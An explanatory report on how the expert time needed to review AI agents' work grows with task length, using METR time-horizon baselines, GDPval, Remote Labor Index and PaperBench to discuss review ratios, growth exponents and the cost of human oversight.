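# How the human time needed to evaluate AI work grows with task length

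## Task length, review time and what it means for one to grow with the other

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task with little or no help. It reads files, runs commands, looks things up and produces a deliverable, such as a software patch, a spreadsheet, a report or a research paper. Agents now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Somebody then has to judge the result, and it is unclear whether review time grows in proportion to task length, more slowly or faster. There is little direct evidence. Nearly all the research on human oversight that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on, for instance, predates agents that work on long tasks.

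How review time grows with task length matters for supervising AI because developers use people's judgements to train systems, and people also have to decide whether to accept a trained system's work. If reviewing a long task takes nearly as long as doing it, the supply of expert hours limits how many long tasks people can properly supervise.

### Task length and time horizon

Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task, regardless of how fast the AI does it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on software and research tasks for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for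 testing financial trades, with a target of a thirtyfold improvement, takes eight hours.

A time horizon describes a model. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

Here L is the task length, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when L equals h, so h is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80%.

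A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours usually works for much less than 16 hours at a stretch, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Sixteen hours is about as far as the measurement reaches, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything higher as unreliable. The gap between agent and human time can be very wide. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 large software projects, sets agents a limit of 2 to 10 hours per task, against estimates of 40 to 400 hours for a human expert. A long run may also just mean that the agent got stuck. Repeated failures can stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

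With a 16-hour horizon, the model still fails half the time on 16-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on for them. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which would put this model's 80% horizon between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. With a fivefold gap, the formula gives a success rate a little under two thirds on 8-hour tasks and a little over one third on 32-hour tasks.

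Those rates hold for METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Everyday work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working on the company's own research succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam adjusts the OpenAI figures upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and still gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), it is contested whether human time on benchmark tasks carries over to messier ones.

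METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, warns that an X-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than X hours to an AI. METR also guesses that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more labour. It adds that somebody would have to measure separately how long people spend checking AI output.

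METR defines a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. A long task is work that doesn't split trivially, like debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand separate answers take roughly a thousand times as long to check as one. How review time grows is less obvious when the parts of a task depend on each other, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it and a reviewer may have to keep much of the work in mind.

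Task length also doesn't measure how rare the necessary skill is. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take about equally long for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that METR wants to factor expertise out, and that length is closer to the number of actions a task requires. That's a reasonable choice for measuring agents, but when counting reviewers' hours, it means that qualified reviewers can be much scarcer for one task than for another of the same length.

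### Four kinds of judgement

"Judging" a deliverable can mean several different jobs, and they don't cost the same.

A reviewer who only has to accept or reject work checks whether it meets a standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and held the results to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None met it. Rejecting work can be quick, because the reviewer can stop at the first disqualifying fault. Accepting it takes longer, because such a fault might be on the last page. This difference can distort comparisons between short and long tasks. Agents fail more often on long tasks, so quick rejections can lower the average review time for the tasks where sound work would take longest to approve.

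A reviewer who compares two versions doesn't have to decide how good the work must be to pass, and can ignore whatever both versions get equally right or wrong. This is fast when the versions are short answers. But if they are forty-page reports that reach different conclusions by different routes, the reviewer can ignore very little and may end up assessing each report separately before comparing them.

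Scoring against a rubric means going through a written list of criteria and awarding points for each. Writing the list also takes expert time, though one list can serve many attempts at the same task. Once the list is written, scoring time depends mostly on how many criteria there are and how hard it is to find the relevant passages. If the list stays at twenty items while the deliverable doubles in size, scoring may take hardly any longer, but the reviewer checks a smaller share of the work.

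Finding every serious error is the most demanding review job, because the reviewer can't stop early. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model checks long deliverables, such as reports and workbooks, claim by claim, since they contain many claims that can be right or wrong independently. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a deliverable with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 200 claims has an 87% chance. The growth rate of review time measured on pairwise comparisons therefore can't be used as the growth rate for finding errors.

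### The review ratio and the growth exponent

Review time, R, is the expert time spent judging one piece of AI work, including the time needed to understand it. The review ratio is R divided by the task length L: if a 10-hour task takes an hour to judge, the ratio is 0.1. To describe how review time changes with length, a simple choice is a power law:

R = a × L^b

In the formula R = aL^b, R is the review time and L is the task length in hours. The constant a is the review time for a one-hour task, and b is the growth exponent. Doubling L multiplies R by 2^b, whatever the starting length. If b is below 1, growth is sublinear and the review ratio, R/L, falls as tasks get longer. If b is exactly 1, growth is linear and the ratio stays constant. If b is above 1, growth is superlinear and the ratio rises.

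The table takes an invented case in which a one-hour task needs 15 minutes of review.

| Growth exponent b | Effect of each doubling of task length on review time | Review of a 1-hour task | Review of a 16-hour task | Review of a 256-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 1 | × 2 | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 64 hours |
| 1.2 | × 2.3 | 15 minutes | 7 hours | 194 hours |

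Raising b from 1 to 1.2 makes little difference on short tasks, but it triples review time at 256 hours. With b at 1.2, review takes as long as the task itself once tasks reach 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. With b at 0.5, review time falls below 2% of task time at 256 hours. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related distinction, treating the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it as separate quantities. In its economic model, human time is finite, and verification is affordable only where its cost stays under a budget.

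Two measurements of task length L and review time R are enough to estimate the exponent as b = log(R2/R1) / log(L2/L1). If review rises from 15 minutes to an hour as tasks go from one hour to eight, b is about 0.67. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the task lengths, which vary greatly with whom the researchers time. METR bases task length on people with little prior context, such as new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of a codebase on a small set of METR's own code changes, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. So a task that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. If judging it takes one hour, the ratio of review time to task length is 0.1 using the contractor's time and between 0.5 and 1.8 using the maintainer's.

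A constant gap like this changes a but not b. But familiarity with a project may well save more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the choice of clock would change b too. Random error in the task lengths also tends to flatten the fitted line, which makes b look smaller than it is. The lengths are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) announced its current set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

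### Where the expert hours go

R covers one reviewer going over the work once. Many long deliverables get more than that, so the total is:

expert hours per task = number of graders × (context acquisition + reading and checking), summed over review rounds

Context acquisition is the learning a reviewer has to do about the task, its sources and its surroundings before judging the work. Suppose three experts review a 20-hour task. Each spends an hour learning the background and two hours reviewing the work. After revisions, each spends 15 minutes refreshing their memory and an hour checking the work again. The first round takes nine hours of expert time and the second takes 3.75, for a total of 12.75. A single reviewer's first pass has a review ratio of 0.15, but the whole review takes expert time equal to 64% of the task's length.

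The main reason to write the terms separately is that each can grow at its own rate. If one reviewer's time grows as L^0.8 and the number of reviewers needed for a reliable verdict grows as L^0.3, total review hours grow as L^1.1. Total review time would then grow faster than task length, even though the time for each individual review grows more slowly.

The time a reviewer needs to acquire context can also make the exponent vary with task length. Suppose acquiring context takes a flat 30 minutes, and reading and checking takes 10% of the task length. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task then raises review time by only 17%, for an apparent exponent of about 0.2. Going from 64 hours to 128 raises it by 93%, for an exponent of about 0.95. A study confined to short tasks would find strongly sublinear growth and badly underestimate how fast review time grows for long ones.

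The time needed to read and check work is hard to predict from its size alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changes to the outside world mattered, an account rename and a message sent to the wrong person. A reviewer who knew where to look could judge this run in a minute or so, but one working through the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did, would also have to read the other 96 actions. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) tests different schedules for human review during a long task and measures the effort of each review by the length of the working deliverable. That is convenient and probably fine for comparing schedules, but as a measure of expert hours it leaves out the time spent learning the background and assumes that every page takes equally long to check.

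### Holding the quality of review fixed

A reviewer can always spend less time and miss more, so a claim about how review time grows with task length means something only if review quality stays the same across lengths. If a team's deliverables double in length and its reviewers still spend an hour on each one, the measured growth exponent will be zero, but only because the review got shallower. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* raises the same problem about reports of large volumes of AI-written code passing through human approval. It points out that the volume doesn't show how deep the review went, how many defects escaped, or whether the approval step changed any verdicts.

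An experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows the trade-off with AI reviewers. An agent attempted tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark while AI critics checked its work and sent it back for revision. One critic and one round gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics in one round gave 65.8% at $0.62, and one critic over four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77. These aren't pure review costs, because much of the extra cost of repeated rounds came from the agent redoing its work, and the reviewers weren't human. Still, anyone quoting the cost of review in that system would have to include the accuracy achieved.

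For human review, the obvious quantity to hold fixed is the detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, but at a fixed rate the reviewer misses more errors in work that contains more of them. Suppose a short deliverable contains 10 errors and a long one contains 40. At a detection rate of 80%, the reviewer misses 2 in the short one and 8 in the long one. To miss no more than 2 in the long one, the reviewer has to find 95% of its errors, and the last few are likely to be the slowest to find. The growth exponent for review time can therefore be lower when the share of errors found is held fixed than when the number missed is held fixed. For a bridge design or a payment system, the harm depends on the number missed.

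## Timing human experts on long tasks

To plot review time against task length, researchers need to know how long tasks take, and the most direct way to find out is to pay skilled people to do them and time the work. METR's baselines come from three sets of tasks, which Kwa and colleagues combined. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

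### How a baseline works

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hires outside contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match people to tasks in their own field.

On an HCAST task, the contractor works in the same computing environment as the AI agents and generally gets the same instructions and tools. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and may point to code, data or documentation. METR asks the contractor to reach a target score as quickly as possible. It records the contractor's screen and audio to check for cheating, and it throws out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and another for beating other people's times on the same task.

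RE-Bench gives contractors eight hours to score as high as they can, and they may use AI tools. METR then rates every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, so a task's "length" is a time limit that METR chose in advance. METR sets the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR timed the one-step tasks differently because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. METR employees did these tasks in a custom web app, which started timing after the general instructions and stopped when the person chose an answer.

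Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the whole sample, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. The measured length of a short task therefore includes a lot of overhead that has little to do with its difficulty.

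### What happens to failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues draw on more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the one-step tasks. For the longer tasks, the paper gives two counts that don't quite match. The main text reports 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench combined (51%), while an appendix reports the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts at HCAST alone (62%). METR elsewhere gives 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench, too few to account for the difference in attempts. RE-Bench doesn't really have a human success rate, because its pass mark is an average of human scores.

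METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For successful attempts of 4, 6 and 18 hours, the geometric mean is about 7.6 hours, while the ordinary average is 9.3.

There are decent reasons for leaving failures out. Many contractors seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a gap in their expertise. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. But a failure by a competent person is also some evidence that the task is hard. On AXRP, Rein suggested using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to account for this. If somebody gives up after six hours, the method records only that the task would have taken them longer. Rein thought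 that METR would need more attempts per task to do this well.

Leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish are likely to be the faster ones. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often succeeded less than half the time on the longer tasks, and are less confident in their time estimates for those tasks. METR also paid for at most eight hours per task, so if a task takes most contractors 12 hours, its measured time will come mainly from the few who needed much less.

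This would inflate the growth exponent for review time. Suppose review time quadruples between a 1-hour task and a 16-hour task, which gives an exponent of 0.5. If the baselines put the longer task at only 8 hours, the same review times give 0.67. Overhead on very short tasks also inflates the exponent, because it narrows the measured gap between short and long tasks.

### From human times to a time horizon

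METR uses the geometric mean as the task length L in the success curve it fits to each model. An agent passes an HCAST task by reaching the contractors' target score, and a RE-Bench task by reaching the average human score. HCAST contains families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. A family of nine then counts as much as three unrelated tasks. METR fits the curve to these weighted results to get the model's time horizon.

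Kwa and colleagues ran the same kind of fit on the contractors and got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though the contractors were paid for up to eight hours. The researchers think this horizon is artificially low, mostly because of the pay scheme.

How accurate the task lengths need to be depends on their use. Kwa and colleagues forecast that within a decade agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, and they argue that this holds even if their absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10. An error that large would make a review ratio wrong by the same factor. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This objection is therefore more serious for review ratios than for the long-run trend. It is less serious for the growth exponent, because a constant bias doesn't change it.

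### What a successful baseline costs

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, METR needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. When every attempt takes L hours:

expected expert hours per successful baseline = L / p

Doubling the task length doubles the human time needed if the success rate stays constant, and more than doubles it if people fail more often on longer tasks.

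People who fail may stop early, which makes failures cheaper. There are (1 − p)/p failures on average before each success, so if a failed attempt takes F hours, the cost becomes:

L + F × (1 − p) / p

This equals L/p when F equals L, and it is never less than L. The table assumes success rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, chosen so that the rate drops below half somewhere between one and eight hours, as it did for METR's contractors.

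| Task length | Assumed success rate | Attempts per success | Expert hours per success if failures run the full length | Expert hours per success if failures stop halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 hours | 40% | 2.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 40 hours | 20% | 5 | 200 | 120 |

The longest task is 40 times as long as the shortest, but its baseline takes 120 times as many expert hours if failed attempts run to full length, and 90 times as many if they stop halfway. One successful time is also weak evidence of how long a task takes. Three successes on the 40-hour task would take 600 expert hours if failed attempts run to full length, which would cost $90,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

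METR's totals give a rough check on the formula. The one-step tasks took seconds each, so nearly all of the 2,529 hours went into the 558 longer attempts, or about 4.5 hours per attempt and 8.8 hours per success, using the counts in the paper's main text. On AXRP, Rein guessed that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly low hundreds of thousands, and said that timing people on tasks of weeks or months would get "pretty expensive". Based on those figures, three successful baselines for a single 40-hour task could cost a large fraction of what all the HCAST baselines did. He said creating the tasks was still the most expensive and difficult part.

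### Most long tasks have estimated lengths

As METR added longer tasks, it measured human times for a smaller share of them. Its first suite had 170 tasks, including 14 of eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for 6 of those 14 (43%). Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced that suite in January 2026, has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but measured times for only 5 of the 31 (16%). Even those five times may not reflect how long people take to finish, because most could come from RE-Bench, where people have attempted every task but each one is counted as eight hours.

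According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models now succeed on most of it, and says METR has to design longer tasks.

Where METR has no successful baseline, it asks experts to estimate the time or uses quality-assurance runs, in which someone does the task to check that it works but without the strict baseline conditions. It also looks at measured times for similar tasks. Rein gave the example of a cybersecurity task that involves finding two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm. He believed that METR had only estimated its length. METR kept 155 tasks from the old suite in the new one and revised the human time estimates for 26 of them.

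Kwa and colleagues also compared estimated with measured times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from public software projects. Annotators had sorted the problems into bands by how long they expected each fix to take. Contractors attempted four problems from the "under 15 minutes" band, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and two from the "1 to 4 hours" band, which took between two and three hours each. Kwa and colleagues used single estimates of 3.9 minutes for the first band and 120 minutes for the second, while the measured averages were 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of eight for the short problems, but by only about 10% for the long ones.

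Part of the gap on the short problems comes from context. The annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which the contractors had not done. Still, an error that depends on task length distorts measurements of growth. The second group of problems is 31 times as long as the first by estimated time, but only four times as long by measured time. If review time also quadrupled between the two groups, the growth exponent would be 0.4 using the estimated lengths and 1 using the measured ones.

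Six problems are far too few to correct other estimates, and none was in the range of eight hours or more, where METR relies on estimates most. The error here is also in the opposite direction from the one caused by leaving out failed attempts, so an exponent fitted to a mixture of measured and estimated lengths could be too high or too low.

### Tasks that take weeks

For tasks of several weeks, the published lengths are mostly educated guesses. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced a benchmark, funded by METR and built by METR and Epoch AI, in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild one of the programs, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. At 40 hours a week, that's 80 to 680 hours. If an expert then spent 20 hours reviewing the result, the review ratio would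 be between 0.03 and 0.25.

METR has also asked people afterwards how long their work took. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither method timed the work directly, and METR calls the number very uncertain. *WeirdML Time Horizons* takes all its task lengths from language models' predictions of how long a typical AI researcher would need, and has no measured times to check them against.

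METR moved further in this direction in November 2026 with its newest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. For one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful.

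### Doing the work and judging it

A baseline measures how long a person takes to do a task. The clock stops when the person submits, and on HCAST and RE-Bench a program then scores the work, so no expert spends time judging it. (METR's staff do check agents' runs for signs of cheating.) Kwa and colleagues timed human scoring only in a side experiment on a few of METR's own code changes. Researchers studying review can therefore take task length, L, from baselines, but they have to measure review time, R, themselves.

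METR picked the tasks with the best-measured lengths so that a program could score them, which makes them an unusual sample for studying review. Kwa and colleagues expect that realistic, difficult long tasks will often need manual grading. Baselines for such tasks would require review time too, because METR couldn't tell whether a contractor had succeeded until an expert judged the work. If each attempt takes R hours to judge, a successful baseline takes an average of (L + R) / p expert hours. For the 40-hour task with a 20% success rate, ten hours of judging per attempt would raise the total from 200 expert hours to 250.

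Task length also includes time spent on work that doesn't appear in the deliverable. The NanoGPT contributors told METR that most of their hours went into ideas that didn't work. A reviewer who only has to confirm a 1% speedup can rerun the final version and ignore the failed ideas. But one judging a research claim may need to know about them, because a result picked from forty experiments is weaker evidence than the same result from a single planned one.

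## How long experts take to grade professional and research deliverables

OpenAI recorded both task length and review time for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets, design files and videos. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. OpenAI then had experts grade AI models' attempts at 220 of them.

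### Review times in GDPval

The graders worked in the occupation each task came from. They saw the request, any reference files and two or more deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. These had no labels showing whether a person or a model had made them, though graders could sometimes recognize a model's work by its style.

The tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, for a review ratio of 0.27. Software logged the review times, but professionals reported their own working times, which others in the same occupation checked and corrected where wrong.

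Patwardhan and colleagues counted only each grader's first judgment of a task. By the second, graders already knew the request and the reference files. The 109 minutes therefore includes time spent learning the background, so it is a better guide to reviewing a one-off piece of work than to grading many attempts at the same task.

The paper also gives a different average length for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would lower the review ratio to 0.19. Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the difference. One figure may average several reviewers' estimates while the other uses corrected times. The longer average is 41% higher than the shorter one, but the average value of the work rises by only 10%, from $361 to $398, so the difference doesn't come from scaling every task's time equally. A few very long tasks in low-paid occupations might account for that. It seems safest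 to treat the ratio as between 0.19 and 0.27.

Both averages describe people doing familiar work. Newcomers, like those in METR's baselines, would take longer on the tasks, so the review ratio would be lower. The graders also had an easier job than many reviewers, because GDPval's requests spell out the full context. A manager reviewing a report may first have to find out what the client agreed to and where the data came from. But GDPval's graders had to read at least two versions, while a manager usually has only one.

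The tasks range from 30 minutes to 100 hours, and half take five hours or less, according to the table that gives the 9.49-hour average. If every review took 109 minutes, the review ratio would be 3.6 for the shortest task and 0.02 for the longest. If review time were proportional to task length, the shortest task would take 6 minutes to review and the longest 19 hours. Either pattern fits an average of 109 minutes. GDPval doesn't break review time down by task length, so it gives one average and no growth exponent.

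### When reviewing an AI's attempt saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to work out whether an expert should try an AI model before doing a task by hand. The expert runs the model once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task. The expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the review time and H is the task length. The win rate, w, is how often graders prefer the model's deliverable to the human's. The expert spends R on every task, but spends H only when the model's deliverable isn't good enough.

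Trying the model saves time if T is less than H:

M + R + (1 − w)H < H

M + R < wH

w > (M + R) / H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, so to break even it needs a win rate of (4.5 + 109) / 404, or 28%. The model's own time is so short that this rate is almost the same as the ratio of review time to task time. If review took half as long as the task, the model would have to win at least half the time.

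GPT-4o took 1.2 minutes per task and won 12.5% of the time. With 109 minutes for an expert to review the output, and 404 minutes to do the task by hand when the model doesn't win, the expected time is 1.2 + 109 + 0.875 × 404 = 464 minutes. This is an hour longer than doing the task by hand from the start, a speed-up of 404 / 464 = 0.87. GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes and won 39.0% of the time, so its expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12.

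All the models in this analysis date from 2025 or earlier, so the table also includes higher, hypothetical win rates. Those rows assume GPT-5's running time and the same 109-minute review. The last column gives review time as a share of the expert's total time, excluding the model's running time.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Speed-up | Review as a share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
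| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87× | 24% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02× | 28% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08× | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12× | 31% |
| Hypothetical | 60% | 275 minutes | 1.47× | 40% |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 194 minutes | 2.08× | 57% |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 113 minutes | 3.56× | 100% |

Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still review every output. Only faster review would save more time.

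An expert could also keep rerunning the model until it produces something good enough. That takes 1/w attempts on average, or eight for GPT-4o and 2.6 for GPT-5. The expert would spend more than twice as long using GPT-4o as doing the task by hand, while GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation understates the speed-up, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. It may also overstate the speed-up, since a model that fails a task once will probably fail the same task again.

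The speed-up also depends heavily on the pass mark. The formula counts a deliverable as a failure whenever the grader prefers the human's, even if the model's is usable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, 23% better than the human's, and most of the others acceptable but weaker. An expert willing to accept anything usable would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work, and the speed-up would be 2.2. However, about 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, and the formula doesn't account for the harm caused by serious errors that the reviewer misses.

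The formula also leaves out any review of the human's work. If a supervisor would also have spent 109 minutes reviewing it, the break-even win rate for GPT-5 falls from 28% to 22%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. If the review ratio stayed at 0.27 for long tasks, trying the model first would waste time beyond some task length. If the ratio fell as tasks got longer, that length would be greater, or there would be no such length if the ratio fell faster than the win rate.

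### Quick rejections of long projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter review times, even though the work took much longer to do. The benchmark has 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. The professionals who did the original work reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. The best AI agent tested, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

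An evaluator reads the client's brief, looks through the input files and the original freelancer's deliverable, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. This took 11.4 minutes on average, a review ratio of 0.007. Comparing two AI deliverables took 17.4 minutes, a ratio of 0.010. These projects were on average about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but deciding whether to accept a deliverable took about a tenth as long as a GDPval review.

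The main reason is that the agents' work was usually bad in obvious ways. About 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on an accept-or-reject decision and 30 on a comparison. Most finished sooner, but the limit would hide any tendency for longer projects to need much longer reviews. They left out kinds of work that are hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end software development.

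The quick rejections seem to have been accurate. Two of the researchers rechecked a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. The 11.4 minutes doesn't include the time the researchers spent rechecking every deliverable that an evaluator had accepted. Each deliverable had two or three evaluators, so its initial reviews took 23 to 34 minutes in total.

With reviews this short, even a very unreliable agent can be worth trying. By GDPval's formula, a client would spend 11 minutes checking Manus's attempt for a 2.5% chance of saving 29 hours, an average saving of 43 minutes. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because Manus's successes were on cheaper projects than average, and a real client wouldn't have a finished human version to compare against.

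Mazeika and colleagues expect review to take longer as AI work improves. If rejecting a deliverable takes 11 minutes and approving one takes two hours, the average review takes 14 minutes when 2.5% of the work is good enough to approve. When half of it is, the average rises to 66 minutes, even if the projects stay the same length. Review times from different years therefore partly reflect how good the models were.

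### Scoring against hundreds of criteria

Scoring with a rubric takes far longer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original authors' code. Each paper has a rubric that divides the work into small pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by importance. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, or about 416 per paper.

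In early trials, human experts took "tens of hours" to grade one attempt. But Starace and colleagues assume 12 hours at $100 an hour when they estimate the cost of human grading. That allows only 1.7 minutes per criterion, while 30 hours would allow 4.3. They had divided the criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. If every criterion took the full 15 minutes, an average paper would take 104 hours to grade.

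The task lengths are just as rough. Starace and colleagues say a replication takes an expert at least several days. They also hired people with a PhD in machine learning, or studying for one, to try replicating some of the papers. On three papers, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4% after 48 hours of work, so a full replication would probably take much longer. For those 48 hours of partial work, the review ratio is 0.25 if grading takes 12 hours and 0.63 if it takes 30.

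A grader using a rubric must check every criterion, even after finding a serious fault, because the score depends on how many criteria the work meets. The grader can fail many criteria quickly when the code for them is missing. Checking every criterion also gives the work credit for partial progress. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

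Writing each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours and involved an original author of the paper being replicated. Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each paper, so a rubric that took 50 hours to write would add about 2.8 hours to each of the 18 attempts. With only one attempt, the rubric would add all 50 hours, and 12 hours of grading would bring the total to 62 expert hours, more than the 48 hours people spent on the replications.

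The number of criteria in a rubric isn't a good measure of task length. The shortest PaperBench rubric has 69 criteria and the longest has 1,963, so grading with the longest would take about 28 times as long if every criterion took the same time. But 1,815 of the criteria in the longest rubric only check that particular experiments ran, and another rubric writer could have grouped those experiments into far fewer criteria without changing the task.

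### Authors reviewing agents' research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had far fewer deliverables reviewed in much more depth. They gave an AI agent a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote each paper reviewed what the agents wrote. One question was how to measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question.

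The reviewers filled in a conference review form for each paper. They summarised the paper, listed its strengths and weaknesses, scored it on four criteria and wrote questions for its "authors". They rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 overall and the data paper 1. They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

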